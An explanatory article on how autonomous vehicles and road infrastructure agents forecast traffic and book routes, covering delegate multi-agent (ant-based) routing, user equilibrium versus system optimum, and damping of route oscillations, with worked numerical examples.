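# How autonomous vehicles and road infrastructure coordinate routes and bookings

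## What do vehicles and roads have to agree on?

Cars and the computers that manage roads and junctions coordinate by settling which vehicle will use which stretch of road and when. Human drivers already do this crudely with traffic bulletins, navigation apps and red lights. Self-driving cars with a radio link can do it more precisely, because their software can request to use a particular junction at a particular second and adjust the car's speed to the reply. Computer scientists and traffic engineers have proposed many such schemes since the early 2000s. The schemes differ mainly in whether the reply is binding and who benefits when cars follow it.

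Most designs divide the work between two kinds of software. A vehicle agent chooses routes and sends requests for one vehicle. An infrastructure agent forecasts load and handles bookings for one piece of infrastructure, such as a road segment or a bridge. *Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems* (Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh, 2007) describes a design of this kind, tested on a simulated crossroads near Brussels. Its vehicle agent runs on a device in the car and holds the car's position, speed and destination. Its infrastructure agents run on networked computers along the road, with one agent for each road segment and crossroads. An intersection's infrastructure agent is called an intersection manager. *Smart Urban Mobility* (2020), a survey, describes one that collects destinations and deadlines from approaching vehicles, including one that has to reach a hospital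 within ten minutes, and sends each vehicle a route.

The agents have to agree on the use of scarce road space. Congestion occurs when demand for a road exceeds its capacity, and Weyns and colleagues call it "a resource coordination problem", in which vehicles have conflicting intentions about the same parts of the network. A car that crosses a bridge at five in the morning does not conflict with one that crosses it at eight, so a useful claim on a road has to specify both a place and a time.

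It is less clear whether the parties to such a conflict share a goal. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, class crossing an intersection as a competitive problem, because each vehicle is trying to cross as soon as possible, and optimising traffic flow as a collaborative one. The collaborative label suits a delivery company's vans better than it suits commuters. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, instead assume that different designers build the agents, that the agents act for different people, and that nobody knows at design time which agents will take part. This assumption affects what a design can guarantee. Weyns and Oquendo (2019), in *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, restrict their architecture to systems "within a single ownership domain",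 which fits the warehouse vehicles in their second test case much better than it fits a city street.

### Reports, forecasts and bookings

At a minimum, a road can report its present traffic, such as a clear bridge or a queue at the tunnel. But a car twenty minutes away from the bridge needs a forecast of the travel time or load there when it arrives. Weyns and Oquendo note that navigation devices already save drivers a good deal of time by steering them around jams, but that the devices react only after a jam has formed.

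A booking is a recorded claim to use a piece of infrastructure at a stated time. Much of the literature calls this a "reservation", but authors use that word for two quite different arrangements, so it needs a strict definition.

When a booking is binding, a vehicle may not enter without it. The standard example is an intersection design that the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone published in 2004. As Weyns and colleagues summarise it, the intersection manager treats the intersection as a grid of tiles, simulates the path of each car that requests a crossing, and rejects the request if another car has already reserved any tile on that path. The rejected car slows down and tries again.

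A declared intention is used only for forecasting and gives no exclusive right to the road. The bookings of Weyns and colleagues are of this kind. A software messenger travels ahead along the route and gives each infrastructure agent the car's expected arrival time. The agent adds the visit to its schedule and predicts longer travel times for later enquirers if the road is filling up. A booking expires unless the vehicle agent keeps renewing it, so a car that changes its plans does not have to cancel. Cars that have declared nothing can still use the road. Ignoring a declared intention therefore makes a forecast slightly wrong, whereas entering a booked junction without a slot may cause a collision.

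SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), a standard last revised in April 2025, distinguishes four kinds of cooperation: status sharing, intent sharing, agreement seeking and prescriptive cooperation, in which one side issues instructions. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *J3216 202107* (2021), gives a vehicle's position and the current phase of a traffic signal as examples of state, a planned trajectory and the signal's timing as examples of intent, and a coordinated merge as an example of something that requires agreement. Status sharing corresponds to a report, intent sharing corresponds to a declared intention, and agreement seeking comes close to a booking. The list has no category for forecasts, presumably because an infrastructure agent works them out from the intents it has received.

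Some recent designs combine several of these. In *MIND-CAVs* (2026), a vision-language model, an AI system that processes images and text, helps each vehicle draft an intent and a short plan of target lanes, speeds and durations. The vehicle sends both to a roadside computer, which arbitrates between different cars' plans. Until the reply arrives, the vehicle follows its last approved plan. The plans cover only lane changes over a short period, far less than a route booking across a city would, but the sequence of declaration, arbitration and approval is the same.

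All of this needs a communication link. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is wireless communication between vehicles, infrastructure and other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, 2024). The equipment is still rare. Fan (2026) reports more than 11,000 smart roadside units in China by early 2026 in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether cellular V2X will become mandatory in cars. Only about 4% of the new passenger cars delivered there in the first half of the year had cellular V2X factory-fitted as standard. India plans to require it in all motor vehicles from October 2028. A car may have to renegotiate its slot at a junction within seconds, so it needs a fast link of this kind. It could declare its intention to use a road half an hour away over an ordinary mobile connection.

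### Travel time rises with load

Forecasts and bookings would be of little use if a road took equally long however many cars were on it. Transport planners have traditionally described the slowdown with the Bureau of Public Roads curve:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (volume ÷ capacity)⁴)

The formula adds less than 1% to trip time when traffic is at half of a road's capacity, 15% at capacity, and 76% at one and a half times capacity. A chapter in the National Academies Press's *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling, Volume 2* traces the curve to freeway data from 1965 and cites later research that found an even weaker effect on speed until a road reaches capacity. On city streets, load is a poor predictor of speed. When the chapter's survey plotted hourly speeds against load on eight streets in the Los Angeles area, a fitted curve accounted for only about 30% of the variation.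 An infrastructure agent would therefore sometimes misjudge travel times even if it knew exactly how many cars were coming.

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher John Wardrop observed that the speed on a road depends on its traffic flow. Planners of his day estimated the speed on each road and then assumed that every vehicle would take the quickest route, but moving the traffic to those routes would change the speeds they had estimated.

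### Two routes and 2,000 cars

In a simple example, 2,000 cars travel from one town to another during the same morning peak, and each can take one of two routes. Route A is short but narrow. It takes 10 minutes when empty, and each car adds 0.6 seconds to the trip of everyone on it, so the trip takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it. Route B is long and wide and always takes 25 minutes. On real roads, travel time doesn't rise in a straight line with traffic as it does on Route A, but using a realistic curve would change only the figures below, not the reasoning.

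Suppose that every driver looks after his or her own travel time. As long as A takes less than 25 minutes, a driver on B gains by switching. The switching stops when

10 + x/100 = 25, which gives x = 1,500.

The other 500 cars take B, and all 2,000 drivers need 25 minutes. This is the user equilibrium, the traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by being the only one to switch routes. Crowding on A has cancelled its whole time advantage, so the trip takes as long as it would if A did not exist.

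Now add up the time that all the cars spend on the road. With x cars on A and the rest on B, the total in car-minutes is

x × (10 + x/100) + 25 × (2,000 − x) = 50,000 − 15x + x²/100 = 44,375 + (x − 750)²/100.

The last term is a square, so its smallest value is zero, at x = 750. With 750 cars, route A takes 17.5 minutes. The other 1,250 cars still take 25 minutes on B, so the average over all cars is 44,375 ÷ 2,000, or about 22.2 minutes. This split is the system optimum, which means it has the lowest total travel time.

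| Cars on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Total car-minutes | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 750 (system optimum) | 17.5 | 25 | 44,375 | 22.2 |
| 1,500 (user equilibrium) | 25 | 25 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 25 | 60,000 | 30 |

This example descends from one the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. He described two roads and remarked that shifting a few carts from one to the other could greatly relieve the first while barely slowing the second. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou was illustrating a general claim about industries with rising costs, not discussing traffic policy. The claim turned out to be wrong, and he dropped the roads from later editions of his book. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s. Wardrop proposed the two patterns, equal journey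 times on every route in use and the lowest average journey time, as alternative criteria for predicting how traffic divides. He thought the first quite likely in practice and the second more efficient.

How much time the optimum saves depends on the network. In the example, the user equilibrium takes 12.7% more time than the optimum. Wardrop worked through a hypothetical case with three routes and found the advantage of the optimum "not very great". Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, cite an estimate of up to 30% for modern road networks and found a gap of 670 vehicle-hours in their own simulation of Barcelona.

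### Knowing and wanting

The drivers in the example reach even the user equilibrium only if they can tell what the others are going to do. Suppose that at the start of the peak every navigation device reads a report of present traffic. Route A is empty and takes 10 minutes, against 25 for the other route, so all 2,000 cars choose it and the trip takes 30. The report was accurate when the devices read it, but the drivers needed to know x, the number of cars that would choose A. Roadside cameras can't measure x because it depends on decisions that people have yet to make. Declared intentions can supply it, provided that enough vehicle agents send them and then do roughly what they announced. The agents don't have to follow their announcements exactly, because by the formula above, 100 cars too many on A at the system optimum add only 100 car-minutes to a total of 44,375.

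If every driver has a perfect forecast and uses it to save their own time, 1,500 of them will take A and everyone will need 25 minutes, rather than the optimal average of 22.2. At the optimum, a driver who switches from B to A cuts her own trip from 25 minutes to 17.51, a saving of 7.49 minutes. She also delays each of the 750 drivers already on A by 0.01 minutes, or 7.5 minutes in total, so her switch adds 0.01 minutes to total travel time. Each later driver who switches saves slightly less and causes slightly more delay, and after 750 switches the whole gain of 5,625 car-minutes is gone.

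Autonomous vehicles might serve the public interest better than human drivers do. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) models autonomous vehicles that minimise the total travel cost to everyone while human drivers minimise their own. If travel costs rise in a suitably regular way (technically, if they are convex), autonomous vehicles that each choose their own route reach the same equilibrium as they would under a central planner. In that model, a traffic control centre adds nothing once the vehicles have the right objective. The outcome then depends on who sets the objective, and Hoffmann and colleagues expect people to demand to arrive as fast as possible whether they are driving or being driven.

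Hoffmann and colleagues propose that drivers take turns on the slower route. In the two-route example, the 2,000 cars would be split into eight groups of 250, with three groups taking A each day. Over eight days, every driver would spend three days at 17.5 minutes and five at 25, an average of about 22.2, which is better than at the user equilibrium. Real networks need longer rotations. In the Barcelona simulation the median was 11 days, and 5% took more than 90. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that penalties for defectors could be optional, because everybody gains from staying in. That may be true over the eight days, but on each of the five slow days a driver could still get to work 7.49 minutes sooner by taking A out of turn, and nothing would prevent this unless the road required a binding booking or charged a toll.

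## How does a vehicle find and book a route?

In the two-route example, drivers could only find out how many others were about to choose Route A if those others declared their intentions. In the design that Weyns and colleagues published in 2007, vehicle agents send their intentions to the roads and request a forecast of how busy each road will be when they arrive. The design is called a delegate multi-agent system because the vehicle agent delegates both tasks to small software messengers, called ants.

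The method comes from factories. *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions* (Holvoet and Valckenaers, 2007) used it to guide half-finished products from machine to machine. Each product's software checked with each machine's software when the work would be finished, and to what quality, if the product arrived at a given time. The machines' software also sent messages back up the production line, leaving information at each junction about the operations ahead. Cars don't need this information, because the device in the car works out every route to the destination up to a maximum length.

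The method suits both factories and roads because messages travel far faster than pallets and cars. An ant can visit every road on a route and return before the car has gone far, so the car still has time to act on the information it brings back.

### Exploring and booking

The vehicle agent sends an exploration ant along each candidate route. At the first road, the ant queries the infrastructure agent for the travel time of a car arriving at, say, 8:10. If the answer is five minutes, the ant queries the second road's agent about an arrival at 8:15. It repeats this until it reaches the destination, then returns to the vehicle agent with a forecast for the whole route. Each query has to use the previous answer because a queue on the first road delays the car's arrival at the second, which may be much busier by then.

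An ant passes from each roadside computer to its neighbour and carries the running total with it, so the car sends one message per route and gets one reply. Holvoet, Weyns and Valckenaers explain in *Patterns of Delegate MAS* (multi-agent system) that if the vehicle agent asked all these questions itself, it would have to hold a separate exchange with one distant computer after another, over connections that might fail at any point.

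The vehicle agent then scores each route:

cost = w_dist × distance + w_time × time spent waiting

The weights w_dist and w_time represent how much a driver minds extra distance and queuing, and they can differ between drivers. The formula leaves out time spent driving at normal speed, but distance is a rough substitute for it.

Next, the vehicle agent sends an intention ant along the route with the best forecast to book it and collect travel times. The new forecast can be worse than the one the vehicle agent used to choose the route, because other cars may have booked since the exploration ants passed. Weyns and colleagues accept this to avoid a two-phase commit, in which the bookings take effect together only after every road on the route has confirmed that it can take the car. Under that procedure, a single refusal on a route of fifty segments would force the vehicle agent to start booking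 again.

The traffic design takes from ant colonies the idea that information fades unless it is renewed. Ants lay a scent trail on the way back from food, which draws other ants along the same path but disappears unless they renew it. A booking also disappears unless it is renewed. Programs that imitate ants more closely make their messengers leave a score on each good path and choose between paths at random, with a bias towards high scores. The messengers described here do neither, and Holvoet and colleagues, two of whom worked on the traffic design, concluded that "smart messages" would be a better name.

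### One car and two routes

Suppose a car sets off at 8:00 and will reach a fork in the road at 8:10. It can take Mill Road (3 km, 4 minutes when clear) and then a bridge (2 km, 2 minutes), or it can take the ring road (6 km, 5 minutes) and then a tunnel (3 km, 3 minutes). Its driver sets both weights to 1, so one kilometre counts as much as one minute in a queue.

At 8:00 the vehicle agent sends out two exploration ants. The first queries Mill Road's agent about arriving at 8:10 and gets a forecast of 5 minutes, including one minute in a queue. It then queries the bridge's agent about 8:15, which forecasts no queue. This route is 5 km long with one minute of waiting, so its cost is 6. The second ant finds no queues on the ring road or in the tunnel, but that route is 9 km long, so its cost is 9. The vehicle agent chooses the bridge route, and an intention ant books Mill Road for 8:10 and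 the bridge for 8:15.

The vehicle agent repeats the exploration every minute and renews its bookings each time. The infrastructure agents discard any booking that isn't renewed for three minutes. Meanwhile, other cars are booking the bridge for about 8:15.

| Time of asking | Queuing on the bridge route | Cost, bridge route | Cost, tunnel route | Arrival by bridge | Arrival by tunnel | Route booked |
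|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 1 min | 6 | 9 | 8:17 | 8:18 | bridge |
| 8:05 | 5 min | 10 | 9 | 8:21 | 8:18 | bridge |
| 8:07 | 7 min | 12 | 9 | 8:23 | 8:18 | tunnel |

At 8:05 the tunnel route scores better than the bridge route, but the car stays with the bridge. In this design, a vehicle agent changes its route only if the best alternative is better by at least a threshold, delta. Delta is 2, and the tunnel route is only one point better. It would get the driver there three minutes sooner, but it is 4 km longer, which reduces its advantage. By 8:07 the gap has grown to three points, so the vehicle agent switches and books the ring road and the tunnel.

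The car last renewed its old bookings at 8:06, so they lapse at 8:09, and for two minutes the infrastructure agents count it on both routes. If each excess car adds 15 seconds to the queue at the bridge, the six-minute queue forecast there represents 24 cars, including this one, which will not arrive. When its booking lapses at 8:09, the forecast drops by 15 seconds if nothing else has changed.

The driver lost nothing by waiting from 8:05 to 8:07, because the fork was still ahead. If the car had passed the fork before 8:07, it would have had to join the queue.

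### How long should a booking last?

The three-minute limit is one way to let bookings lapse. The other is to let them shrink, and the program of Weyns and colleagues reduces every booking at each step of the simulation by a fixed evaporation rate. Holvoet and colleagues give a typical formula for this kind of fading:

new value = (1 − ρ) × old value + new deposit

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a car deposits 0.5 on a road at every step while it intends to go there. The road's agent counts it as 0.5 of a car after the first step, 0.75 after the second, and nearly 1 after a few more. Once the car changes its plans, its weight halves at each step and falls to about 0.03 after five. With a ρ of 0.1 and deposits of 0.1, a car that had reached full weight would still count as 0.59 of a car five steps after changing its plans, and a new booking would build up just as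 slowly.

Quick fading therefore keeps forecasts more up to date, but cars have to send more messages. It also removes from the forecast any car that misses a few renewals because of a bad connection, even though the car is still on its way.

Slow fading also steadies the system. Holvoet and colleagues warn that one agent's change of plan alters the others' options, so a single switch can set off a cascade. They recommend some inertia, which can come from fading information or from a reluctance to reconsider, such as delta provides. Too much inertia keeps cars on routes that no longer make sense, but with too little, agents may spend more time adapting than doing their work. Cars that decide at the same moment pose a separate problem because the forecast cannot yet include their choices, as Varga (2017) points out in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*.

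### A test near Brussels

Weyns and colleagues tested their design in a simulation of the Leonard crossroads, a well-known bottleneck where the E411 motorway meets the Brussels ring. The network had 195 road segments and four main crossroads. They simulated a small morning peak by releasing 500 vehicles from two entry points, roughly what one motorway lane can carry in a quarter of an hour. Cars from the southern entry could take a short detour, a long detour, or the central motorway, where traffic from the other entry was already causing congestion.

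The experiment varied only the weights that drivers gave to distance and waiting. Its five settings ranged from drivers caring only about distance to drivers caring only about waiting. As the weight shifted from distance to waiting, more drivers left the motorway for the detours. Average travel time was lowest when the two weights were equal and highest at the two extremes.

The worked example shows why considering only distance or only waiting works badly. A driver who counts only distance would take the bridge however long the queue grew. A driver who counts only waiting would have chosen the tunnel route at 8:00 to avoid a one-minute queue on the bridge route, driving 4 km further and arriving a minute later. Equal weights have no special status, though, because their effect depends on the units. If the simulation had measured distance in miles rather than kilometres, the same weights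 would have given distance less influence.

The test shows that cars that use forecasts can beat cars that always take the shortest road. It doesn't compare them with cars that listen to traffic reports, which would have been a harder test even in 2007. Weyns and colleagues also kept delta and the evaporation rate at 1 in their published results. If their rate works like ρ in the formula above, a booking disappeared after one step unless the car renewed it. Either way, the test gives little information about these two settings, which determine how stable the traffic will be.

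### Why slots fail on an open road

Three years later, Claes and Holvoet's *Maintaining a Distributed Symbiotic Relationship Using Delegate MultiAgent Systems* (2010) kept the ants but dropped the reservations. By their account, each infrastructure agent in the 2007 design divided its road into discrete pieces, kept track of the reservations on them, and used those reservations to work out travel times. The reservations did not stop anyone from entering the road, but the forecasts were reliable only if cars more or less kept to their slots. Claes and Holvoet think that reservations work well in most of the fields where engineers had used them, such as manufacturing, but argue that traffic is different.

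Claes and Holvoet raise three objections to booking slots on the road. First, vehicles differ in size and speed, so it is hard to keep a timetable of who will occupy which piece of road. Second, a car without a booking can "steal" a slot from one that has booked, which makes later reservations wrong as well. They take this point from Dresner and Stone, whose own intersection design depends on booked slots. Third, even if every vehicle took part, nobody controls an open road closely enough to enforce the slots.

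One car that takes a slot it hasn't booked can delay many others. Suppose a road has one slot every two seconds and cars have booked 90% of them. If a car without a booking takes a booked slot, it pushes the owner into the next one, which is probably booked too, and the delay passes back from car to car until it reaches a gap. If the gaps fall at random, an average of ten cars miss their slots. Over five minutes, the number of cars using the road rises only from 135 to 136, so an agent that only estimates how busy the road will be is barely affected, but an agent that keeps a timetable has, on average, ten wrong entries.

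Claes and Holvoet did not test this argument, since they did not run a version with slots alongside their new one. Their last objection applies fully on most stretches of road, where nothing can hold a car back. At a junction with a signal or a bridge with a barrier, it applies only to the extent that drivers would ignore the signal.

### Small simulations instead

In the new version, intention ants still travel along the chosen route, but instead of claiming a slot, they leave a mark at each road to register one more expected car. The mark fades unless the car renews it. Each infrastructure agent adds up the marks to estimate how many cars will soon be on its road. When an exploration ant queries an arrival time, such as 8:15, the agent runs a small simulation of that road to predict what would happen if the car arrived then.

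The simulation needs a rule for how speed falls as the road fills up. For example, cars on a 1 km road might travel at 60 km/h, less 1 km/h for each car already there. The agent simulates the expected arrivals in order, with the ant's hypothetical car added. If there are 10 other cars on the road when that car enters, it will take 72 seconds, and if there are 30, it will take two minutes. The agent returns the result and discards the hypothetical car, which will affect later forecasts only if an intention ant announces it. The exploration ant then takes the car's exit time to the next road, where another simulation starts from it. In this way the ants coordinate the separate simulations, which don't have to exchange data directly.

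Each agent runs on a computer beside the road it predicts, so it can compare its forecasts with the actual traffic and adjust the rule, which Claes and Holvoet mention as an advantage. This might also compensate for cars that announce nothing, since an agent that predicted 100 cars and repeatedly counted 150 could learn to scale up its estimates. But it would have to learn this separately for different hours and days, and its estimates would be wrong whenever the share of cars that announce nothing changed.

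The computing load looks manageable in theory. If 10,000 cars each explored three routes of 50 roads once a minute and then sent an intention ant along one of them, the ants would make two million visits a minute. On a network of 1,600 roads, each infrastructure agent would handle about 21 visits a second if they were evenly spread, and considerably more on busy roads. Claes and Holvoet did not examine this question because they were measuring travel times, not computer performance.

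### A test in Leuven

Their experiment was much larger than the one at the Leonard crossroads. It had 28,800 vehicles on a map of over 1,600 roads in and around the Belgian city of Leuven. Origins and destinations were random, but most trips started outside the ring road and ended outside it on the other side of town, so many drivers could go either through the city or around it. Cars entered the network at a steady rate in some runs, while busy and quiet periods alternated in others.

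This time, Claes and Holvoet compared the ant-based design with satellite navigation that suggests ways around existing jams reported over the Traffic Message Channel, a radio service. The same cars entered in the same order under both methods. The gain was the percentage by which the ant-based design reduced the average trip time, so a fall from 20 minutes to 18 would be a 10% gain.

The gain grew with the number of cars entering per second, as one would expect, since in light traffic there is little congestion to foresee and both methods send cars along much the same roads. Claes and Holvoet write that the averages give only a limited picture, and that on the whole their method was "on par with" the established one. The averages also don't show how many drivers lost time so that others could gain it.

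The runs with ants did not include any cars that ignored the system. Claes and Holvoet had given up reservations partly because of such cars, but their experiment does not show whether the replacement handles them any better. The comparison with radio bulletins is also somewhat dated, but navigation systems in 2019 still relied mainly on past or nearly current travel times, according to *Design analysis of a decentralized equilibrium-routing strategy for intelligent vehicles* (Mahajan, Hegyi and colleagues, 2019). These are better reports than a radio bulletin, but they are not forecasts based on where other drivers are going.

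### What later versions achieved

Claes, Holvoet and Weyns continued the work in *A Decentralized Approach for Anticipatory Vehicle Routing Using Delegate Multiagent Systems* (2011), and Claes completed further research in 2015. According to Mahajan and colleagues, who were not part of the Leuven group, the simulated city-sized networks in these two works reached a user equilibrium even when the system guided only 40% of the vehicles.

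In the two-route example, guiding 40% of the drivers can be enough to restore the equilibrium. If 1,200 of the 2,000 drivers take Route A without guidance, the other 800 can restore it by sending 300 cars to A and 500 to B. Fewer than 500 guided cars could not do this. However, the method does not move traffic from the equilibrium to the faster system optimum.

Mahajan and colleagues later examined a version of the design in which a neural network for each road predicts its travel time from the announced routes. They were concerned that forecast errors would build up along a route. If Mill Road's forecast is two minutes too low, the ant requests the bridge's forecast for 8:13 instead of 8:15. Even if that forecast is perfect, it is for the wrong time and may miss the start of the queue. They also replaced the fixed threshold with a partly random choice. One parameter sets how strongly a car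 responds to the time it could save by switching, and another sets how often it reconsiders. Their simulations suggested that forecast accuracy and routing quality would hold up in larger networks, but they ran them on three simple layouts with one origin and one destination.

### Who runs the agents?

None of this strictly requires computers along the road. Claes and Holvoet describe an earlier system by Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith in which every car sent its intended route to a central service, which forecast the traffic and sent the forecast back to its subscribers. Claes and Holvoet preferred to spread the work over the roads because a single centre can become a bottleneck, and its failure stops the whole system. But a single centre is much easier to build, and Varga notes that the operators of Google Maps and Waze already know where their users are going and could, in theory, use that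 for predictions. He also considers an authority that would assign each car an exact route, much as an airport directs aircraft on the ground, but he doubts that passengers would accept it if it often gave them longer routes for the common good.

In both Leuven designs, the driver makes the final decision, and each driver can weigh distance and delay as they like. Both designs assume that every vehicle agent follows the same rules when it announces a route. A single owner could ensure this, and Weyns and Oquendo assume one in their later architecture, which covers the traffic system too. They also assume an almost continuous connection and surroundings that change far more slowly than messages travel.

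On a public road, with cars from many manufacturers, letting bookings expire only partly replaces the control a single owner would have. Expiry removes the booking of a car that has changed its plans or broken down. It doesn't stop false bookings, because in these designs a vehicle agent could book a road it had no intention of using and renew the booking every minute at no cost.

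## Does a traffic forecast stay true once vehicles act on it?

Even if every vehicle agent announces its route honestly, a traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert. If many drivers take the route that a navigation system predicts to be fastest, that route may become so congested that it is no longer the fastest.

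A traffic forecast can become false when drivers act on it, but it can also be self-consistent, meaning that it comes true when they do. Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith (2000), in *Link Travel Time Prediction for Decentralized Route Guidance Architectures*, define anticipatory route guidance as routes computed from predicted travel times that come true once drivers know them.

In the two-route example, only a forecast of 25 minutes for both routes can meet this definition. Route B always takes 25 minutes, so only the figure for Route A can be wrong. If the forecast for A is below 25 minutes, all 2,000 cars choose A, which then takes 30. If it is above 25, no cars choose A, which then takes 10. A forecast of exactly 25 comes true only if 1,500 cars take A, but it gives drivers no reason to prefer either route, so something other than the forecast has to divide the cars.

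### Forecasting and rerouting in a loop

Lafortune (1990), an engineer at the University of Michigan, described a feedback loop in which the choice of routes depends on forecast travel times, which in turn depend on the routes chosen. SAVaNT, a program by his Michigan colleagues Kaufman, Smith and Wunderlich, handles this by starting with a guess at every car's route and simulating the resulting traffic. It then computes the fastest route for each car under the simulated travel times, and repeats both steps with the new routes until they stop changing.

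Kaufman, Smith and Wunderlich (1997), in *User-Equilibrium Properties of Fixed Points in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, write the goal as an equation:

R(A(π)) = π

Here π is a routing plan, which gives the next road for every combination of junction, time and destination. A turns the plan into travel times, and R turns travel times into a plan of fastest routes. A plan that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point, because applying A and then R returns it unchanged. Kaufman and colleagues prove that every fixed point is a user equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by leaving the plan. If a driver could, R would have returned the faster route, and the plan would have changed.

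The loop doesn't always reach a fixed point, where another round would leave the plans unchanged. In a small test network it often did so within ten rounds, but in some experiments it kept repeating the same sequence of plans. The simplest example has two identical roads and one group of cars that the program always sends together. Whichever road the group takes, the other looks faster, so the plan keeps switching.

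The two-route example behaves in the same way if all the cars react at once:

| Round | Forecast for A (minutes) | Forecast for B (minutes) | Cars that choose A | Actual time on A (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 2,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 2,000 | 30 |

This only wastes processing time in a computer, but drivers who acted each morning on the previous day's travel times would alternate between 30-minute and 25-minute trips. They would average 27.5 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for everyone at the user equilibrium.

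### One booking at a time

If the cars book one after another and each booking updates the forecast, the swings stop. The first car gets a forecast of 10.01 minutes for Route A, the 750th gets 17.5 minutes, and the 1,500th gets 25. The next car would need 25.01 minutes on Route A, so it and the 499 cars after it book Route B. No car can then save time by switching routes.

The early forecasts were still far too low. The first driver booked a trip forecast to take 10 minutes, but it will take 25 because the forecast left out everyone who booked later. Route B would also have taken 25 minutes, so she would not have gained by switching, but she might have left home earlier. Her forecast becomes accurate only as her vehicle agent repeats its query while other cars book.

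The bookings also lead to the user equilibrium, not the system optimum, at which only 750 cars take Route A. An operator might try to get closer to the optimum by adjusting the information that drivers receive. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) analyses parallel routes between one origin and one destination, in a model where drivers are more likely to choose routes that look better. It identifies a class of traffic information, based on the density of cars on each route, that leads to a single stable pattern and keeps every route flowing freely. In a numerical example, such information also reduces total travel time "without compromising credibility". This approach probably has limits, because to hold Route A at 750 cars, an operator would have to convince drivers that a 17.5-minute trip takes 25 minutes, and those who made the trip would notice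 the difference.

### Damping the swings

Real cars don't book one at a time, and thousands of vehicle agents may reconsider their routes in the same minute. The switching threshold from the Leonard crossroads design is one remedy, but it can fail if the cars still move together. Suppose all 2,000 cars are on Route A, which takes 30 minutes, and each car switches only to save more than 5 minutes. Route B would save exactly 5, so they all stay on A. With a threshold of 4 minutes, they all move to B and then back again, because the empty Route A is now 15 minutes faster.

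In the first case, the forecast of 30 minutes on A and 25 on B comes true every day, even though the drivers are in the worst possible pattern. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses a toy traffic model to warn about this kind of lock-in, where a routing system looks accurate because it has shaped the traffic to match its own measurements.

Staggering the decisions works better. Suppose that each minute before departure, one car in ten, chosen at random, picks the route with the shorter forecast. The number of cars planning to take A falls from 2,000 to 1,800, then 1,620, then 1,458. After that it stays between 1,350 and 1,550, so the forecast for A stays between 23.5 and 25.5 minutes.

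Old data weakens this remedy. If the cars use counts that are five minutes old, they keep leaving A for five minutes after A stops being the slower route. The number of cars on A then swings between about 830 and 1,730, and the travel time on A between 18 and 27 minutes. Letting only one car in a hundred reconsider each minute would keep the overshoot to about 80 cars, but the first correction would take 29 minutes instead of three.

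A cooldown period, during which a car that has just switched may not switch again, also reduces the number of cars that can react. It does little if all the cars switched together, because their cooldowns also end together. Random cooldown lengths would avoid that.

Another option is to divide the traffic between routes and adjust the split gradually. Kaufman and colleagues proposed this in 1997, with the following rule for two routes:

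new share on A = (old share on A + s_B) ÷ (1 + s_A + s_B)

Here s_A is how much longer Route A takes than the faster route, and s_B is the same for Route B. The faster route has an s of zero, so the rule moves traffic towards it, and moves more when the difference is larger.

How well the rule works depends on the size of the correction. With all 2,000 cars on A and s measured in minutes, the rule cuts the number on A to 333, then raises it to 1,868, and the number soon settles into swinging between 400 and 1,867. With s in hours, each correction is much smaller. The number on A falls to 1,846, then 1,745, and reaches 1,521 after ten rounds, close to the equilibrium. Kaufman and colleagues prove that a balanced split exists if travel times change smoothly with traffic, but they don't prove that repeating the rule will find it. They note that an adjustment can move traffic further from equilibrium.

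### A recent test of rerouting limits

In *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos (2026) limit each vehicle to three route changes, at least four seconds apart. Their controller normally rejects any route that is more than 12% longer than the current one or doesn't lower estimated emissions. They simulated three small street networks with staged collisions and bus-stop blockages, with 5% to 50% of vehicles automated.

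Vehicles under this controller changed route 0.014 times per trip, compared with 0.030 for the two fastest alternatives. Their trips took 0.56% longer, or 1.3 seconds on a trip of just under four minutes. Vehicles that never changed route took only a tenth of a second longer than that. Rerouting hardly affected trip times on these networks, so the test gives little evidence about whether the limits would prevent swings in heavy traffic.

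It also isn't clear that forecasting made the routes steadier. A version of the controller that used only live traffic data changed route almost as rarely, at 0.016 times per trip. The cooldown can't explain the difference either, because the two fastest alternatives had a cooldown of 60 seconds. The limits on detours and emissions are a more likely cause.

The controller's neural network predicted traffic 5 and 10 seconds ahead less accurately than a forecast that assumed nothing would change. At 30 seconds, the no-change forecast still had the lowest average error. The network's inputs were current conditions, such as speed and the number of vehicles on each road, but not the routes vehicles intended to take.

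*Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that takes route choices as an input and estimates the total travel time they would cause. It needs much less computation than a detailed simulation. At a congested point in the network, its predictions followed the changes caused by different route choices, which models based on observed flows missed. A model like this could speed up the forecasting loop by replacing the new simulation needed in every round.

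### When more drivers follow the forecast

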